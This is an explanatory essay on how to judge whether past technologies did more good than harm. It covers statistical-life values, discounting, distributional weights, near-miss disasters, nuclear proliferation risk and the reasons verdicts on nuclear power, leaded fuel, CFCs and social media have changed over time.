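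The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. Other agencies set their own figures, and the Environmental Protection Agency has recently used $12 million, according to Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*.

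The dollar value placed on a life can decide the verdict. In the earlier example, replacing gas with nuclear power cost about $7.3 million for each death prevented, which was too expensive if a life is valued at $5 million but worthwhile at $14.2 million.

Analysts also have to decide whether to count every death the same. The estimate of $2.2 billion a year in damage from leaded racing fuel is based on the few years of life that each victim lost. Valuing each of the 4,000 deaths at $14.2 million would raise the estimate to about $57 billion. Counting years makes sense if the time people lose is what matters, but Milford notes that economists still need to work out how the value of a year changes with age.

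In 2024 the US consumer safety agency doubled the value of a statistical life for anyone under 18, and in February 2026 it went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Federal Register notice (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach.

### Whether to price a death at all

Many people think some losses should not be priced. A worker who accepts a slightly riskier job for slightly higher pay has not agreed to die for $14.2 million, and a child who breathes exhaust fumes has not agreed to any risk. On this view, pricing lets one person's profit cancel a wrong done to another. Even Milford, who wants agencies to keep estimating health benefits, concedes that pricing them is "value-laden" and can obscure the risks themselves.

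The usual reply is that people put a price on lives anyway when they make decisions about safety. A government that refuses to spend $5 million on a crash barrier that would save one life has implicitly valued that life at less than $5 million. Judgments about the past work the same way. If a technology was worth $10 billion to its users and killed 1,000 people, anyone who says the gain outweighed the deaths has valued each life at less than $10 million.

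This reply is right about overall verdicts, but it doesn't show that the price put on a life should come from workers' pay, or that consent is irrelevant. Someone judging a past technology also has more freedom than a government that must decide whether to build the barrier. They can report the deaths and the money separately, along with the price per life at which the verdict would change.

### The American dispute over clean air

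In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced this in a rule on gas turbines, which power the grid and, increasingly, data centres. In its analysis, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". For smaller rules it had multiplied tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, although a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. It also considers the benefits especially uncertain where the air already meets legal limits.

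Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges for decades, and that expert reviews support counting benefits below the legal limits. The agency still gives the costs to industry in dollars, though those are uncertain too.

The agency had valued the health benefits of an earlier, stricter version of the rule at $107 million to $505 million, according to a petition quoted by the campaign group EDF. It reported net savings to industry of $34 million to $87 million for the final version, at a 3% discount rate, but gave no figure for health benefits.

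The agency has a point about averages, but a wide range would express the uncertainty better than a blank. A reader who sees $34 million on one side and nothing on the other will conclude that the rule is worth having, regardless of the pollution. Here, even the direction of the health effect is unclear. The agency's yearly forecasts of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, add up to between a cut of about 765 tons and an increase of about 220 tons by 2032. The forecasts stop that year, while the savings include 30 years of fuel for each efficient turbine.

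Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the rule in court in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the EPA's air office, said the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not ruled on how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

### Effects that come later

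To compare effects in different years, analysts use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count future effects for less than present ones:

Present value = future value / (1 + *r*)^years

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 20 at once and causes a harm of 100 fifty years later.

| Discount rate | What the harm counts for | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37 | −17 |
| 3% | 23 | −3 |
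| UK government rate (3.5% for 30 years, then 3%) | 20 | About 0 |
| 7% | 3 | +17 |

With a constant discount rate, the verdict changes at about 3.3%, whether the analyst uses values from the beginning or the end of the fifty years. Switching to the later year's values multiplies the benefit and the harm by the same number, so the sign of the net result stays the same.

For the turbine rule, raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% lowers the cost of stricter controls by a fifth, from $19.4 million to $15.5 million. But it lowers the net savings from efficient turbines by about 60%, because most of the fuel savings come years after the purchase.

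The 7% rate reflects what private investors expect to earn, while the lower American rates are closer to the interest on government debt. Britain builds its rate from a formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *μg*

Here *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, 2% a year, and *μ*, which the Treasury sets at 1, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. *ρ* is 1.5%, of which 1% allows for the risk of a catastrophe and 0.5% is a pure preference for the present. Cerruti (2026), in *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, finds it hard to justify valuing present generations above later ones and recommends setting that preference to zero. This would lower the initial rate only from 3.5% to 3%, because most of the rate comes from growth.

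Economic growth is a good reason to discount future money, because an extra pound matters less to a richer person. It is a poor reason to discount future deaths, since dying matters no less to someone who is richer. If analysts raise the value of a statistical life by 2% a year as incomes grow, and then discount at 3.5%, the effective discount rate is about 1.5%. A death fifty years from now then counts for nearly half as much as one today, compared with about a fifth if the value of a statistical life stayed fixed.

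Official American guidance on discount rates has recently changed direction twice. The 2003 version told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. Xie recounts in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the Biden administration replaced these with 2% in November 2023, after proposing 1.7% in its draft. The rate fell to 1.1% for very distant effects, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump then ordered officials to bring back the 2003 version, as EDGI describes in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, and the turbine analysis uses 3% and 7%. The guidance therefore gave a harm fifty years away more weight and then less, without any new evidence about a particular harm.

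In December 2025 the British Treasury began a review of its own rate, partly to check that it treats projects with long-term benefits fairly.

### Why a rich person's dollar counts for too much

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A customer who would pay $60 for a box of chocolates may be richer than one who would pay $30, and may not enjoy them more. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, explains that adding up money measures gives more weight to wealthier people, because "a dollar is a dollar" and they have more dollars. If the same people had different incomes, they would offer different sums, and a technology whose total gains had exceeded its losses might show a net loss.

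Distributional weights correct for this by counting a dollar for more when it goes to someone poorer. One common weight is:

Weight = (reference income / person's income)^*μ*

With *μ* at 1, as in the British discount rate, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. Imagine a technology that affects only two people, with the richer person's income as the reference:

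| | Income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $100,000 | +$1,000 | 1 | +$1,000 |
| Ben | $10,000 | −$400 | 10 | −$4,000 |
| Total | | +$600 | | −$3,000 |

The technology is worth having without weights and clearly harmful with them. The verdict reverses at any *μ* above about 0.4.

Economists who prefer the unweighted sum point out that Anna could pay Ben $500 and both would be better off. They would leave helping the poor to taxes and benefits. This argument is reasonable for a future policy, but for a past technology we can check whether anyone paid. Nobody compensated the children who grew up beside busy roads for the lead in their blood. An analyst who rejects weights should also explain why it is right to discount future gains on the grounds that our descendants will be richer, since that applies the same reasoning between generations.

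*Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use distributional weights, and that doing so would overcome a bias against people on low incomes. The 2023 US guidance, Circular A-4, recommended these weights. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the nine experts who reviewed the draft, reports that the reviewers mostly thought the proposed changes on both discounting and distribution were ill-advised.

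American agencies generally use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor, which removes some of the bias toward the rich within the country, but global totals often keep that bias. For example, the estimate that lead costs $3.4 trillion counts lost earnings, so an IQ point lost in North America adds far more to the total than one lost in Africa.

### The people who lived through the change

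Some people argue that the largest technological changes in history harmed most of those who lived through them, although later generations gained. Farming produced more food, but it also led to poorer diets and to larger populations that fought larger wars. Early industry made cheap goods but killed workers in factories and crowded their families into filthy cities.

The evidence on farming comes mainly from bones. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied 167 ancient European skeletons and compared each person's height with the height predicted from their DNA. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were almost 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests hungrier or sicker childhoods. But a disease marks people's bones only if they survive it for a while, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone tougher than a neighbour who died quickly.

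The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. It stayed at about 40 in the country as a whole, since most people did not live in large cities.

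Early industry clearly harmed many city dwellers, but the claim that it harmed most people is doubtful. The claim is weaker still if we compare industry with what might have happened without it. England's population doubled between 1801 and 1851. Without industry, the larger population would have had to live mainly off the same farmland, and wages might well have fallen. The case against farming is stronger, although hunter-gatherers might also have run short of food as their numbers grew.

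The total across all generations depends on the discount rate, so it doesn't settle whether farming did more good than harm. At a rate of 1% a year, a loss to the first farmers outweighs a gain 20,000 times as large a thousand years later. With no discounting, the gains to the billions of people who live well today far outweigh the early farmers' losses. The later generations can't compensate the earlier ones in either case.

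It is better to judge a technology's effects on each generation separately. An analyst could say that industrialization did more good than harm for British people born after 1850, but probably did the reverse for those who grew up in Manchester in the 1830s. Some technologies, such as vaccines and clean water, don't need separate judgments because they helped even the first people who got them.

### People who would not otherwise exist

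Gains to later generations are also hard to count, because many of the people who gained would never have been born without the technology. The Consilience Project notes that artificial fertiliser greatly increased the food supply, and therefore the number of people. Even a technology that leaves the population the same size changes who is in it. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child, and after several generations nearly everyone is different.

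We normally say that a technology benefited someone if they are better off than they would have been without it. We can't make that comparison for someone who would not have existed without the technology, because they have no alternative life to compare with. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. An analyst who counted only the people who would have lived either way would have almost nobody left to count after a century or two.

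Most studies avoid the problem by comparing groups. The research on lead and earnings compares the average earnings of adults born in dirtier air with those of adults born in cleaner air, so it does not matter whether the same people would have been born in either case. This works well when the technology hardly changes the number of births.

When the population does change, the analyst has to choose between average and total well-being. Suppose a million hunter-gatherers would each have had a life worth 50, and farming replaces them with ten million people whose lives are each worth 40. The average falls by a fifth, while the total rises from 50 million to 400 million. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters, and about whether creating a happy person counts as a benefit at all. Because of this disagreement, even an analyst with complete records of the first farmers' lives could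 not settle whether farming was worth having. The disagreement matters most for anything that affects humanity's whole future.

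## Counting disasters that did not happen

Evaluators can only value and discount the effects they have listed, and a list drawn from the historical record leaves out disasters that nearly happened. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, a study for insurers, Gordon Woo (2018) calls history "just one realization of what might have happened". A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in fifty years, so a technology may have a good record because it was safe or because its users were lucky.

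### Judging the bet by its result

People find it hard to ignore luck even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions in their first experiment. In one, a man of 55 had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

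Across all the matched pairs, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher only 9% of the time. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. A later experiment ruled this out by using a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 people rated his choice from −30 to 30:

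| His choice | What the wheel did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The students in the first experiment read both endings of each story, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, though that estimate is imprecise. People judging a real technology are in the same position, because they see only one outcome.

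### Two ways to treat a danger that passed

The case for counting only what happened is that a verdict on outcomes concerns how people's lives went, and a dam that could have burst but didn't drowned nobody. Deaths and illnesses also leave evidence, whereas an expected loss depends on a probability that nobody observed. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, assign it a small probability, and calculate an expected loss large enough to settle the argument.

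The same trick works in the other direction. *Extreme Non-Event Attribution*, a tongue-in-cheek post from AEI, an American think tank, considers Hurricane Erin, which missed the coast. Computer models suggest that a single storm could do more than $1 trillion of damage, so the post argues that if human influence on the climate helped to keep Erin away, it should get credit for the disaster that didn't happen. A serious calculation would multiply the trillion dollars by the chance of a direct hit, and would include the storms that climate change had steered towards land. Still, the joke shows how easily such credits and debits can accumulate.

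The case for subtracting the expected loss is that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. The value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to reduce their risk of death, and they pay whether or not the accident would have happened. It would be odd to use that value to count deaths but leave out the risk itself. Counting only outcomes also means reaching opposite verdicts on two identical dams if heavier rain destroys one of them. Anyone deciding whether to build a third dam needs to know the risk of failure as well as the fact that one survived.

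Counting what happened is enough to say how things turned out. To know whether the technology was worth the risk, or whether to do something similar again, we need an adjusted figure:

Adjusted net benefit = realised net benefit − Σ (probability × loss)

The sum includes the disasters that could have happened but did not. Judging the technology means comparing the world with it to the world without it, so the probability used for each disaster should be the extra chance that the technology added.

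The analyst should estimate how likely the disaster was using everything learned since, including the fact that it did not happen. That fact deserves only limited weight. Suppose engineers thought a dam's chance of bursting was either 10% or 50%, and considered both equally likely, for an average of 30%. After the dam survives, the 10% figure looks more plausible, but the average falls only to 24%.

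The formula overcounts harm if an analyst applies it to many technologies and adds up the results. Suppose ten dams each have a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people, and one of them bursts. The formula assigns 1,000 deaths to that dam and 100 to each of the others, for a total of 1,900, but the expected toll was 1,000. To remove luck completely, the analyst would have to assign 100 deaths to each dam, including the one that burst.

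### The break-even test for nuclear power

When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, an analyst can work out how high it would have to be to reverse the verdict:

Break-even probability = lives saved / lives the disaster would have cost

For nuclear power, the disaster that matters most is a nuclear war that civil programmes made more likely by helping countries to get the bomb. If they raised the chance of a war killing 100 million people by 1.84 percentage points, the expected loss cancels the 1.84 million lives that nuclear power saved by replacing mostly coal. The threshold is about ten times lower if it replaced gas:

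| What nuclear power replaced | Lives saved, 1971–2009 | Break-even for a war killing 100 million | Break-even for a war killing 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly coal | 1.84 million | 1.84 points | 0.037 points |
| Gas | 180,000 | 0.18 points | 0.0036 points |
| Low-carbon sources | About 0 | Any increase | Any increase |

Toon and colleagues (2019) estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill 50 to 125 million people directly, so 100 million is a reasonable figure for that war. The last column is closer to a war between the United States and Russia. In *The Background of an Ozone Researcher*, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen describes how he and John Birks realised in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities and forests could block sunlight and ruin harvests. A later international study concluded that these effects could kill far more people than the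 explosions. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine.

### Did civil programmes spread the bomb?

Civil nuclear technology has clearly helped some weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs home, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

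*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found instead that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme trains engineers, but it also brings inspectors and lets foreign suppliers threaten to cut off supplies. The United States used this kind of pressure to stop weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons, only India and Pakistan had commercial power stations before they had a bomb, and Israel and North Korea still have none. Civil reactors have also destroyed weapons material. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted weapons uranium equivalent to 20,000 warheads, and American power stations used it as fuel.

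Both findings could be right. The agreements Fuhrmann studied cover research reactors and training as well as power stations, and a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. Research reactors and enrichment plants seem to have contributed more to weapons programmes than power stations did. An analyst therefore has to decide whether "nuclear power" includes them, and whether countries would have had them anyway.

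Suppose the chance of a war between India and Pakistan since 1998, when both tested nuclear weapons, was 5%, and that such a war would have killed 100 million people. Suppose also that civil nuclear power accounts for a quarter of that chance. Its share is then 1.25 percentage points, or 1.25 million expected deaths. Nuclear power still comes out ahead of coal by about 600,000 lives, but behind gas by more than a million. The 5% and the quarter are both guesses, and doubling either would put nuclear power behind coal too. The benefits and risks should also cover the same period. The 1.84 million figure stops at 2009, so an analyst who includes risks after that year should include the benefits as well.

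Nuclear power probably still comes out better than coal, because most of the danger of nuclear war comes from countries that would have had the bomb even without nuclear power. But this conclusion is much less certain than the count of actual deaths suggests. The comparison with gas could go either way, which we could never learn by counting accident victims.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses can give a better estimate of the risk of disaster than guessing. The analyst lists them and estimates the chance that each would have ended in disaster. Twenty near misses with a 2% chance each would make the probability of at least one disaster about 33%.

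American regulators estimate how likely near misses at nuclear reactors were to become accidents. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The regulators later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 0.6% chance of core damage over the previous year.

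The best-known near misses with nuclear weapons, such as the Cuban missile crisis, involved the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries had bombs before nuclear power stations, so most of that risk should not be counted against nuclear power. India's accidental firing of an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 is more relevant. Records of near misses are incomplete because armed forces keep many incidents secret. They can also mislead, since an operator who reports every fault looks more dangerous than one who hides them.

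Woo and Johnson point out in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk* that near misses are far more common than disasters, which gives analysts more to learn from. For example, they argue that imagining a worse version of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in 2015 would have left the world better prepared for COVID-19.

Woo calls such a worse version of the past a downward counterfactual. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* describes how to look for one. Analysts start with a real event and take turns suggesting a change that would have made the loss slightly worse, perhaps by 10%, until nobody can think of another plausible change. According to Temblor's *To find a Black Swan event, think about the unthinkable*, the analysts can vary the event's location, energy and timing, as well as the human response.

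The paper's most striking example starts with an EgyptAir pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner into the Atlantic in October 1999, after taking off from New York. The crash would have been worse near the coast, where it might have killed people in boats, and worse still in crowded Queens. It would have been even worse if the pilot had turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. Osama bin Laden reportedly thought of this when he heard about the crash, nearly two years before the attacks of September 2001.

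But Woo built that chain after the attacks, knowing where it had to end. Someone starting from the same crash in 1999 could have built hundreds of other chains, nearly all leading to things that never happened. As Woo told Temblor, the method shows only "that something is a possibility".

Computer simulations can sometimes estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. After record rain flooded south-east England in the winter of 2013–14, researchers simulated the region's weather from 1981 to 2015 many times. They found a 7% chance in any winter that at least one month would break the existing rainfall record. Over ten winters that comes to about 52%, which leaves about a 48% chance of a decade without a new record.

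### A worse Fukushima

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident shows the danger of relying on short records. Seismologists had assumed that no earthquake in the region could exceed magnitude 8.2, but the one in 2011 reached 9.0. Sand left by a tsunami in 869 pointed to an earlier earthquake, which researchers now estimate at magnitude 8.6 or more. Some had suggested in 2007 that it might have been close to 9. Lin, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*, attribute such surprises partly to the difference between human and geological timescales.

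The Fukushima accident could also have been worse. During the crisis, the Japanese government commissioned a worst-case scenario in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave. The actual evacuation killed about 2,200 of the 160,000 people who had to move, or about 1.4%. At the same rate, evacuating the 35 million people of Greater Tokyo would have killed about 480,000. If the chance of this was 1%, which is only a guess, the expected loss was 4,800 deaths. Adding these would roughly double the 4,900 deaths attributed to nuclear power worldwide from 1971 to 2009, but would hardly affect a comparison with coal.

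### When nothing has ever gone wrong

If an event has never happened, statisticians can still put an upper limit on its probability. Suppose it has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* years, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

Upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the "rule of three". If the yearly chance of a disaster were above the limit, a record with no disasters would occur less than 5% of the time.

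Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. After 81 years without nuclear war, the upper limit on its annual probability is 3.7%. At that rate, a nuclear war within a century would be almost certain. The true figure may be far lower, but the absence of war cannot establish that. It also cannot show whether civil nuclear programmes added 1.84 percentage points to the risk over several decades, because the effect would be much too small to detect.

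Reactors have a longer record, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. No mainstream estimate attributes 100,000 deaths to a single reactor accident. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 3 in 20,000 per reactor-year on the chance of one. With 440 reactors in operation, a risk at that limit could still mean one such accident every 15 years. Engineers have good reasons to think the real risk is much smaller, but those reasons come from studying how reactors fail, not from the absence of such accidents so far.

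### Why averages understate rare disasters

An analyst might instead take the average loss from past accidents and assume that the future will be similar. This works badly when a few huge accidents do most of the damage. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied the cost of nuclear accidents. They found that, since Three Mile Island, the chance that an accident's cost exceeds *x* has followed roughly this rule:

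Chance of exceeding *x* = (minimum cost / *x*)^0.55

An accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times less likely. Larger accidents therefore add more to the expected loss than smaller ones, and the expected loss is infinite unless something caps the damage.

With a minimum cost of $20 million, about one accident in 160 would cost more than $200 billion, roughly the scale of Fukushima. If $200 billion were the most an accident could cost, the average would be $2.8 billion. Raising the cap to $2 trillion nearly triples the average to $7.9 billion, although no accident has ever cost that much. Past accidents provide little basis for choosing the cap. The exponent is uncertain too, because it depends on a small number of large accidents.

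In *Downward counterfactual search for cascading losses* (2024), Woo traces such patterns to cascades, in which one failure sets off another. At Fukushima, for instance, the tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps, and three reactors melted down.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

A record without disasters is even harder to interpret if the disaster would have killed everyone who might have recorded it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this problem in 2010. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* explains that observers cannot find an event in their past that was severe enough to prevent any later observers, so estimates of how likely such events are will be too low if they are based on the historical record.

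Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. A disaster strikes half of them, and kills everyone on 90% of the planets it strikes. That leaves 500 planets with a clean history and 50 with a record of a disaster they survived. Historians on the remaining planets would find a disaster in only 50 of 550 histories, or 9%, although the true chance was 50%. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance that it kills everyone, the share they find is:

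Observed share = *P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*)

As *Q* approaches 1, the observed share falls to zero, however large *P* is.

Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Suppose a planet is equally likely to be safe or to have had a 90% chance of destruction. If its people treat their survival as ordinary evidence, they should be 91% confident that it was safe. If they reason that they could never have observed anything else, they should stay at 50%. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that using the historical record in these cases does not produce the bias that Ćirković and his co-authors described.

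The dispute matters a great deal for anyone who cites humanity's survival as proof that its most dangerous inventions were safe. It has little bearing on reactor accidents or a war that kills 100 million people, because billions of people would survive to record them.

### If refrigerators had used bromine

The world was also lucky that CFCs contain chlorine rather than bromine. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen said he thought that if industry had developed similar compounds containing bromine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole "everywhere and at all seasons" during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone than chlorine, and it is active without cold cloud particles. Chlorine needs those particles to do its worst damage, which is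 why the actual hole opened over Antarctica in spring.

Before 1974, nobody was looking for damage to the ozone layer from CFCs. James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs over the Atlantic, wrote in the early 1970s that their presence in the air posed "no conceivable hazard". The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also depended on a British team that had kept measuring ozone there since the late 1950s. In an interview published as *Paul Crutzen*, Crutzen called the episode "a close call".

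How much of this belongs in the account depends on which odds we use. Crutzen mentions that industry might have chosen bromine instead of chlorine, and that chlorine might have behaved more like bromine. With hindsight, the second had no chance of happening, because chlorine's chemistry is fixed, but engineers in 1930 didn't know that chemistry, so for them it was a real risk. The chance that industry would choose bromine was probably small, since bromine is heavier and more expensive, though manufacturers did put bromine compounds into fire extinguishers.

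The adjusted formula uses hindsight, so it would add only a little to the harm of CFCs. The odds as they looked in 1930 are more useful to someone deciding whether to release another long-lived chemical, because that person, like the engineers then, can't count on favorable chemistry.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

A danger still ahead could also overturn a favourable verdict. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year. If life keeps getting better, people in every later year are better off than they would have been. Economists usually consider only this gain, but humanity will eventually end, and Ord argues that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether it also brings that end forward.

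Suppose humanity has four periods left, in which the quality of life would be 50, 60, 70 and 80. Progress then moves forward by one period:

| | Quality of life in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 260 |
| Faster progress, same end date | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 300 |
| Faster progress, end comes one period sooner | 60, 70, 80 | 210 |

If something outside our control ends humanity, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, faster progress lets people skip the first and worst period and gain a better one at the end. But if humanity ends because it invents something fatal, faster progress also brings that invention forward, so people lose the first period without gaining a better one at the end.

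If Ord is right, no amount of evidence that past inventions improved people's lives can settle whether speeding up those inventions was good. Ord does not say which ending is more likely or claim that progress is bad, and the argument leaves open whether progress is better than standing still.

The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably badly governed, so its lost years would have been worth less. That would shrink the loss in the last row of the table, but not turn it into a gain. Another reply, in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth could then get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

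This second reply is stronger, because it challenges the assumption that the end moves with progress. Whether it does depends on the kind of danger. If each year spent with nuclear weapons carries some risk, reaching a safer world sooner means fewer risky years, but hurrying towards an invention doesn't help if the risk comes from the invention itself. Ord suggests considering advancing some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, ahead of others. Judging a technology in retrospect therefore means looking at how it affected later risks, instead of crediting it with progress in general.

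### Paying for success

Ignoring disasters that could have happened but didn't can also encourage people to take bad risks. In an impact market, investors pay for a charitable project at the start, and a funder buys the credit from them later if the project did good, so the funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author object in *Impact Markets May Incentivize Predictably Net-Negative Projects* (2022) that investors can lose only the money they put in, however much harm the project does to others.

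Suppose a project costs $1 million and has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $30 million of harm. On average it does $10 million of harm. If a funder pays $10 million for a success and nothing for a failure, investors can expect $5 million back, so they will go ahead. The funder sees only the successes it buys and may think the scheme is working well.

The adjusted formula would help. After a success, the funder would subtract the expected loss of $15 million from the $10 million of good and pay nothing. But if the possible harm were only $15 million, the expected loss would be $7.5 million, and the funder would still pay $2.5 million for a project that did more harm than good on average. This happens because the formula subtracts the expected harm from the actual benefit. To stop rewarding lucky gambles, the funder has to base the payment on the project's expected net benefit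 when it began, counting the chances of both success and failure.

Counting disasters that did not happen requires an honest estimate of how badly the project might have gone. The people who know most about its near misses are usually also seeking funding, which gives them a reason to bias that estimate.

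## Why verdicts change, and how to forecast a later one

Even a careful account of a technology's harms and near misses may not last. An engineer who compared CFCs with ammonia in 1950 would have called CFCs a great improvement, but by 1990 governments had agreed to phase them out.

Verdicts change for four reasons. Researchers may discover an effect the technology has had all along, as they did with lead in children's blood. The technology may start to have new effects, perhaps because many more people use it. Better substitutes may appear. Or people may change what they value, or whose gains and losses they count.

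Only the discovery of an effect that had already occurred at the time of the earlier verdict shows that the verdict was mistaken. An analyst who concluded in 2008 that Facebook had so far done more good than harm could still have been right, even if Facebook helped to spread propaganda in 2016. Similarly, cheap wind power is a reason to build fewer reactors today, but it doesn't mean that building reactors in the 1970s was a mistake.

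| Technology | Date | Turning point | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1979 and 1986 | Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | New effects |
| | 1990s and 2000s | Analysts begin to count the greenhouse gases it avoids | Changed scope |
| | 2010s | Wind and solar power become cheap | Changed substitutes |
| Leaded fuel | 1975 | New cars have catalytic converters, which lead ruins | New effects |
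| | By 1985 | Blood tests show how much lead came from petrol | New facts |
| | 2019 to 2023 | Studies link it to deaths among older people and to lower earnings | New facts |
| CFCs | 1974 | Molina and Rowland explain how they could destroy ozone | New facts |
| | 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | New effects |
| | Early 1990s | Replacements go on sale | Changed substitutes |
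| Social media | 2011 | Protesters organise on it during the Arab Spring | New effects |
| | 2016 to 2018 | Election propaganda and privacy scandals | New effects |
| | 2025 | Economists count the losses of people without accounts | Changed scope |

Some of these events changed the verdict for more than one reason. Chernobyl killed people, which was a new effect, and it also taught engineers how that type of reactor could fail. An analyst who had already subtracted expected accident losses from nuclear power's benefits would have had to revise the verdict less in 1986 than one who had assumed those losses were zero.

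### What the polls measure

Public opinion can also change for reasons that have little to do with a technology's effects. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 57% of Americans supported using nuclear energy in 1994 and 62% did in 2010. A majority opposed it in 2016, but by 2025 support was back at 61%.

Gallup points out that fuel was relatively cheap in 2016, when support for nuclear power was at its lowest, so people may have felt less need for other kinds of energy. It suggests that inflation after 2021 helped support recover. Neither explanation depends on how many lives nuclear power saves. The Fukushima accident does not obviously explain the low point, since supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, four years later.

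The level of support also depends on the question:

- In 2026, 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share so far, but 53% would oppose a plant in their own area, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).
- About six in ten favoured building more plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*.
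- In March 2026, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).
- A survey by Bisconti Research (2026) found that 87% thought nuclear energy would be important in meeting the country's electricity needs.

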